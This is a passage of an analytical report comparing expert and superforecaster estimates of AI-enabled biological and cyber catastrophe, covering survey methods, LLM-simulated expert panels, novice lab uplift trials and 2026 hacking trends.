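In the 2022 tournament, experts gave much higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than superforecasters did. The two groups have generally been closer since. The table compares their medians. Its last column uses odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so gaps between high probabilities look small.

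| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' odds relative to superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 times |
| Engineered-pathogen catastrophe by 2100 (asked in 2022) | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 times |
| $10 billion worm in 2026, no further AI progress | about 5% | about 12% | 2.6 times |
| $10 billion worm in 2026, with the AI capability | 15% | 41% | 3.9 times |
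| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% | 62% | 0.7 times |

Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers in the 2025 biological survey. Halstead and Righetti report that the median expert and superforecaster in their worm study generally agreed on the risk's order of magnitude. Agreement on order of magnitude is a loose standard, since the tournament's medians for AI catastrophe were also within a factor of ten of each other.

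Self-selection probably explains part of the 2022 gap, because many more of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) shows how much opinion varies among AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic AI risks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

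The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry seek them out. Either way, a survey that recruits mainly from the safety field will get higher estimates. But self-selection can't be the whole explanation, because the biological survey recruited some of its experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, where concern is presumably common, and their answers were still close to the superforecasters'.

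Shared reading may also have brought the two groups' estimates closer together. Everyone in the worm survey received the same 16-page briefing, which included an account of past attacks. But the tournament's participants also had the same background material on AI, and they still disagreed widely.

Narrower questions are a better explanation. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why 11 domain experts who were worried about AI disagreed with 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median worried participant gave 2045 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic gave 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. A forecaster estimating the chance of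 a worm in 2026 can ignore most of these disagreements, because the question specifies the year, what AI can do and how the developer releases it.

The size of the gap between these 22 people also depended heavily on the question:

| Outcome | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
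| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The existential catastrophe question covered extinction and a permanent collapse of civilization. The worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the skeptics', but its estimate for severe harm over a thousand years was only a third higher. Karger and colleagues found a related pattern in the tournament, where strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. The biological and cyber surveys asked about a single year, one to three years ahead, which probably removed much of the disagreement. This evidence is limited because at most eight experts answered the direct questions about worms.

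### One high answer among ten

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a disaster. Two say 0.1%, two say 0.2%, two say 0.3%, two say 0.5% and two say 1%. One of the experts who said 1% then changes her answer to 40%.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.3% | 0.42% | 0.31% |
| After one answer changes | 0.3% | 4.3% | 0.45% |

The mean rises tenfold, to more than four times the highest estimate from the other nine experts, while the median stays the same. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten answers, rises by less than 50%.

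If a reader thinks all ten experts are equally likely to be right, the mean is the probability to use, because the one worried expert might know something the others don't. If she suspects the 40% came from a misread question, the median is safer. But the median can hide real dissent, since it would be the same if four of the ten experts said 40%.

The MIT-led Delphi study reports means, which suit its answer format because the means for the five levels of harm add up to 100 points, while the medians generally would not. But Saeri and colleagues also report that the experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level, and a mean and a median are likely to differ most when there is such disagreement.

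The 95% interval around the panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, allows a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. If all 84 experts in that category answered, the interval implies a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average) of about 29 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, such a large spread usually means many low answers and a few very high ones. For example, if 63 experts had said 4% and 21 had said 72%, the mean would be 21%, the standard deviation would be close to that estimate and the median would be 4%.

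The true median could be higher or lower than that. The team has published its data, so anyone can calculate the median. Without it, readers comparing the panel's 21% with a median from a forecasting study can't tell how much of the difference comes from the experts' beliefs and how much from the averaging.

### Percentages, odds and example values

The organizers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the public about human extinction. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When the question used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

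Someone who considers extinction very unlikely may write 5% because it feels like a small number. Examples of rare accidents remind people that they can give much smaller numbers. The examples may also have pulled answers down toward their own low probabilities, a bias called anchoring. Neither format shows what the public believes, and many respondents may have had no particular number in mind.

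A member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised the organizers. He expected a smaller effect on the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. His reasoning is plausible, but biological risk estimates are small enough for the format to matter even among specialists. Some of the wide spread in the later survey of 77 forecasters on human-caused outbreaks may reflect how people handle small numbers. Asking half of such a panel for percentages and the other half for odds would test this.

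Specialists may also anchor on other people's estimates. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates or ranges, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median for human extinction from AI was 3%, close enough to make anchoring plausible. The superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%, so the list either had limited influence or affected the two groups differently.

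Halstead and Righetti left their own probabilities out of the worm briefing to avoid this problem. They now think it would have been better to share the full report, including their estimates, because they would have learned why respondents disagreed with them. Researchers could get both benefits by asking respondents for an answer before they see the estimates and again afterward.

They also tested the wording of their questions on small groups twice before the main survey, but still changed one set of questions between waves. They first asked what attackers could and would do within three months, then extended this to twelve months to match the yearly risk they wanted to estimate.

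### Asking for the total or for its parts

In the worm survey, experts directly forecast a baseline risk of about 12% a year, but their answers about attackers' abilities and willingness implied about 38%. The two figures cover different sizes of attack, but splitting a question into parts can also change the answer by itself.

Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a forecast into parts improves accuracy in some cases, because the parts can be easier to judge than the whole. Knowing which part people disagree about also shows which experiment would be most useful. But they cite other research in which simple models forecast as well as complex ones, or better, when data is sparse. Researchers also make more choices when a model has more parts, and outsiders can't easily check them all.

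The number of steps can determine the result. Someone who knows nothing about an attack and answers 50% for every step will arrive at an overall probability of 3% if the researcher lists five steps and 0.1% if there are ten. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who overestimates each of five quantities by half will get a product 7.6 times the correct value.

For the worm model, Halstead and Righetti did not ask respondents how much damage an attack would cause, because they thought the question depended more on economics than on knowledge of hacking. They used their own figure for all three groups. The model's results for the authors, experts and superforecasters agree to within a factor of ten partly because of that shared figure. The direct forecasts of damage, which didn't depend on it, were much higher.

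Conditional questions may exaggerate the effect of AI. A respondent who estimates a risk with and without a dramatic new capability may feel that the two numbers ought to differ. This could be one more reason why forecasters surveyed after AI had matched the virologists still answered 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% that experts in the 2025 biological survey had given for that scenario. Researchers could test for this effect by asking a different, randomly chosen group about each scenario.

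Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody can check one whose condition never comes true. Halstead and Righetti list the lack of scoring and feedback among the limitations of their survey.

### Learning or conformity

When experts' estimates converge over the rounds of a Delphi study, the experts may have learned from one another's reasons, cleared up a misunderstanding, or simply conformed to the group.

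Saeri and colleagues showed their experts the group's written comments and charts of its answers. They argue that anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with prominent people. The survey pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which made them easy to leave unchanged. Some experts left before the last round, and if those with unusual views were more likely to leave, the remaining answers would look more alike even if nobody had changed their mind. The experts still disagreed considerably about catastrophic outcomes at the end, so any pressure to conform was not overwhelming.

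In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, longer discussion produced little agreement. Skeptics and a more worried group read, wrote and talked over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median member of the worried group spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not credit the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement, since each side could summarize the other's case well.

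Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best would close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups also cared a great deal about whether their own peers would change their minds. People evidently treat their peers' opinions as evidence, which is sensible if the peers are well informed and reached their views independently, but in a Delphi study they may be reacting to one another.

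Respondents to the worm survey did not discuss their answers, which kept the answers independent but left any misunderstandings uncorrected. When a study publishes both its first-round and final answers, readers can see how much discussion changed them.

### AI models in place of experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used language models instead of human experts for most of its attack types. *Scalable Delphi* (Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, 2026) tested how well this method works for cyber risk.

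Lorenz and Fritz gave one language model five roles, such as malware analyst and security compliance officer. Each simulated expert made an estimate and explained it. The model then summarized the explanations as a neutral mediator, and the experts could revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz ran the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

For the first test, they took published scores of AI systems on three sets of hacking and security tasks, hid one score at a time and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the others. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Much of this was easy to achieve on one set, BountyBench, where guessing the average score for each type of task already gave a correlation of 0.79. On another, Cybench, the correlation was near zero or negative until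 the panel learned which AI systems and tasks the scores belonged to, and then rose above 0.85, so the panel was using relevant knowledge at least on those tasks.

This is very different from estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Many of the hidden scores were success rates of tens of percent on tasks that AI systems had already attempted. A model could predict those well and still be unable to distinguish a 0.3% yearly risk from a 0.03% one.

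The second test compared the simulated panels with two human panels from an earlier study. All the panels estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI of a given ability. The two human panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel, Panel A, by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed from Panel A's by 12.8 points.

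Agreement with Panel A is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth. GPT-5.1 must have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points on average. If Panel B was right, the simulated experts reproduced Panel A's mistake. Language models also learn from the reports and articles that security specialists read, so humans and models may make the same errors.

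The humans and models differed most on a task that human experts had flagged as easier than its solving time suggested. The humans estimated 30% to 39%, while the models estimated 51% to 61%. The models may have relied on the solving time without adjusting for the fact that it was misleading.

Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, and the estimates changed by only two or three points on average. They conclude that the procedure matters more than the roles. The small change also suggests that five simulated experts provide much less information than five independent opinions would, so close agreement among them is little reason for confidence in their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz present the method as a complement to human judgment and recommend testing it separately in other fields, such as biosecurity.

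### Should experts give probabilities at all?

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to single probabilities because they mix randomness with ignorance. He also recommends reporting two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence that an event will happen, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

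An expert divides 100% among evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). Lohn applies this to the starting forecasts from the institute's 2023 project, which differed by a factor of 250, and shows that both groups could have had the same belief:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
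|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

These divisions are hypothetical, because nobody asked the participants for them. If the divisions were right, the two sides would agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about the case against it. The same method could show whether a virologist's 0.3% estimate rests on strong evidence that attacks fail or on very little evidence of any kind.

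Combining several experts' answers this way is difficult. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined belief is 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but only 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula, if the rest is evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming. He also acknowledges that experts have had more practice with probabilities and that belief and plausibility are still numbers assigned to something nobody can know. High plausibility also doesn't help much with ranking, because a poorly understood cyber disaster and a poorly understood epidemic could both score close to 100%.

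Halstead and Righetti accept much of this criticism but still defend explicit numbers. They agree that a single figure can mislead when experts are deeply uncertain, and that readers tend to give numbers too much weight. But they argue that the main alternative, intuition, is also subject to bias and is harder to examine. Two people who both call a worm "a serious risk" may not notice that one means 1% and the other 40%. If they give numbers, they can find the assumption they disagree about. Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

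They recommend giving wide intervals and a verbal statement of confidence with each estimate, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Lohn's proposed measures of how much evidence is behind an estimate could be reported alongside these intervals, which show how far off the estimate might be.

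## How the forecasts compare with what has happened since

Forecasters have underestimated AI on one measure and overestimated it on another. They expected it to match leading virologists on a written test after 2030, but it did so in April 2025. They also expected the AI of mid-2025 to more than double novices' success in a laboratory, but a trial found no significant benefit. Their estimates of disaster are much harder to check, because such events are so rare that a few years without one provide little evidence.

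### Test results came early

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biological survey, most experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought it would not match the best virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched that team in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. By then, AI had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, doing well on long-answer questions about biological threats.

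Test scores have kept rising since. In 2026 an unreleased model scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other model SecureBio had tested. But higher scores are becoming less informative. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that developers could once rule out some risks by showing that AI did worse than experts on biology tests. That argument no longer works, but a high score does not prove that a person could use the model's answers in a laboratory.

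Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked their short-term forecasts. On average, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Experts also did better than superforecasters on three AI benchmarks, although they too had thought the actual scores unlikely. Across all settled questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

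### Has AI reached the worm study's condition?

In mid-2025, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The study's summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but its body gives 2032 and 2030.

AI was then good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them, though it became much better at exploiting them within a year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. The company's Mythos model, previewed in April 2026, succeeded 181 times on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look conservative.

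*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that two later OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without human help, which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. Both succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get through it.

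Even so, nobody has shown that AI meets the study's exact condition. The British institute tested AI working alone, but the condition is about what hackers can do with AI's help. Breaking into one network also doesn't require an elite exploit. To count as elite, an exploit must work against software on more than 10 million systems and meet other criteria. In mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti knew of no AI-made exploit that met them all. The closest worked against an operating system that only a small fraction of servers use.

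They considered the condition unmet, but could not rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it. The December results make it more likely that such a model would. If AI can break into a hardened network for $168, the condition is generous in allowing three months of a hacker's full-time work. The leading companies may therefore already have models capable enough to meet the condition, at least two years before the earliest median forecast.

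The forecasts of a 41% or 15% chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage assumed unrestricted public access to the AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not give that access to their strongest models, so the forecasts still do not apply directly.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps people with laboratory work comes from a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences.

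The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a session on using AI, but no other instruction. Participants had to work out how to do each task and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, which together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

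Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Because so few succeeded, the relative effect of AI is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of 2.6 times.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The table shows their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

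| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Four people with AI succeeded, whereas about 21 would have if the 27% forecast had been right. The 12% forecast for the internet group was also too high, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

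Virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who do lab work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. But they expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double, so the virologists' main mistake was misjudging novices rather than the effect of AI. The institute warns that the differences between groups are noisy. None was statistically significant, although the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the repeated samples it drew from the data.

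The trial gives some support to the idea that AI helped a little. People with AI did better in four of the five tasks (the core three, a preliminary exercise and a measurement task). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had planned in advance.

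Righetti's main AI scenario assumed a trial would show that AI raised the share of science graduates who could produce an influenza virus by ten percentage points. The Active Site trial used different tasks and participants, but it is the closest available test of that assumption. Based on the published counts, a rough 95% interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from a decrease of nine percentage points to an increase of six. The mid-2025 models therefore probably had a smaller effect than he assumed.

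### How the result changed the risk forecasts

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

Forecasters who had predicted the trial well were slightly less worried to begin with. Among the 15 most accurate, ten of them superforecasters, the median estimate was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterward. These differences are small compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. Their estimates varied much less in the second survey, probably in part because the trial addressed a question they had disagreed about, which was how capable novices were even without AI. But some forecasters may have just moved toward the group.

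The institute also asked forecasters how the results of a repeat trial with newer AI would affect their forecasts. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold gain, the median forecast for an outbreak would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%.

The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Novices without AI achieved 6.6% in 2025, so the forecasters evidently expected another year of AI progress to make hardly any difference. They may be relying too heavily on a single trial of models that were already out of date when its results appeared. Some caution is reasonable after one surprising result, but forecasters had recently underestimated AI's progress on tests by five years or more.

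### Why AI helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. During the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

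However, much of the AI's advice was also wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The reanalysis looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so it looked as though most had failed at the practical work.

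The notebooks are evidence against this. Many of the 56 requested several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt. If only those 29 had a real chance, the success rate in the practical part was 41%, not 21%.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and his co-authors found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could show a larger benefit.

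Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both sides, since more than nine in ten novices failed but five succeeded in eight weeks using only the internet.

The trial may also overstate or understate what real attackers could do with AI. Real attackers would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied. But a co-author of the trial writes for METR that participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. An attacker might spend much longer than eight weeks learning, and other companies might build tools that make the same model more useful.

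### Other studies of AI's help

Several other studies have measured how much AI helps people with biological tasks. Most of the entries below come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Type of task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work, Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | No evidence of benefit |
| Laboratory work, pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Trend in favor of AI, but too few people to be sure |
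| Laboratory work, Active Site, 2025 | 153 | No significant benefit for the core tasks |
| Planning, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Not listed | Scores 2.53 times as high with AI |
| Biology questions on a computer, 2026 | 57 | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high with AI |

AI has helped much more with written work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17% with AI. The exception was a set of long virology questions, on which people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a statistically similar result. Everyone received the main scientific paper on the subject for those questions, and the researchers suspect that AI's advantage in the other tasks came partly from finding relevant literature.

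A newer trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared how well the company's Beam model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection concluded that neither gave material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the result is weak evidence that the models are harmless. Participants did no laboratory work, and the company's laboratory trials of more capable models are still at an early stage.

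None of the laboratory trials tested whether AI helps trained scientists. This is a serious gap because, in Righetti's model, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk that exists before new AI capabilities. Advice on why an experiment failed may be more useful to someone who already knows how to run one. The co-author writing for METR wants researchers to pilot trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

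### Does the 1.5% epidemic forecast now apply?

The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. AI has done that, yet later forecasters put the risk at 0.3% and then 0.2%. The 1.5% should not simply replace the current estimate, because it was based only on that condition and what the experts knew at the time. People now also know the result of the laboratory trial, how AI companies have responded and how attackers have behaved.

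That does not explain the first 0.3%, which the forecasters gave before seeing the trial's results. Some may not have heard of the test result, and others may have been counting on safeguards. But the safeguards in the 2025 survey included rules that governments had not yet imposed.

The strongest explanation is that the later forecasters thought a written test was a poor measure of practical ability. The two groups gave similar estimates of the risk if people succeeded at practical work with AI. The later group estimated a 1.3% risk if half of novices completed the trial's core tasks with AI, and the earlier experts estimated 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus. They disagreed much more about what passing the virology test would mean.

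The trial supports the later group's view for novices using the AI of mid-2025. A model that outperformed most virologists on the test did not turn novices into competent virologists. This is a good reason to put the present risk below 1.5%, but it does not show that 0.2% is right, because the trial did not include experts or the much stronger models of 2026.

### Attacks in autumn 2026

CyberScoop (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacking since September 2026. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

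In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, but it is unclear how many of the breaches involved AI.

None of these reports describes a worm or any other single attack that caused $10 billion in damage. Ordinary breaches can rise sharply without such an attack, because most affect a single organization. The rise still matters for the forecasts because it shows that many people are willing to use AI for attacks once they can, as respondents in the worm study expected.

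In October, conditions came closer to those a worm would need. Security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and word of the flaws leaked early. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, while the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days later, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers but that no mass attack was known. Defenders acted quickly in this case, but they may not manage it every time, especially if attackers find the flaw first.

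If 2026 ends without a $10 billion worm, that will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' 5% over the experts' baseline of 12%, because a year without one has a 95% chance under the superforecasters' forecast and an 88% chance under the experts'.

### What years without a disaster can show

Experts on weapons of mass destruction may have overestimated the danger before. In a 2005 poll by US Senator Richard Lugar, proliferation specialists gave even odds to an attack with such weapons within five years. No mass-casualty attack of the kind they feared had happened by 2010, although insurgents in Iraq had set off truck bombs containing chlorine, which a loose definition of a chemical attack would include.

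One such failure is only mild evidence against the specialists. A 5% forecast would have implied a 95% chance of five years without an attack, while the survey implied 50%, so the outcome favors the lower forecast by slightly less than two to one. The survey also covered four types of weapon, so its 50% is not a forecast for biological weapons alone. Still, the outcome shows that widespread alarm among specialists is not proof of a high risk.

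The outbreak forecasts are far harder to test. They are for 2028, which has not arrived, and a year without an outbreak is only about 1.003 times as likely (0.9997/0.997) under a yearly risk of 0.03% as under one of 0.3%. It would take roughly 1,100 such years to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1. Distinguishing 1.5% from 0.3% with the same confidence would take about 250 years without an outbreak, and AI would keep changing during that time.

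A single outbreak would be much more informative, favoring an estimate of 1.5% over one of 0.3% by five to one, and 0.3% over 0.03% by ten to one. Waiting for one would be a bad way to test the estimates, so forecasters have to rely on questions that can be settled sooner. But the 2022 tournament gives little help in deciding whose disaster estimates to trust, because participants who were more accurate on its near-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about human extinction.
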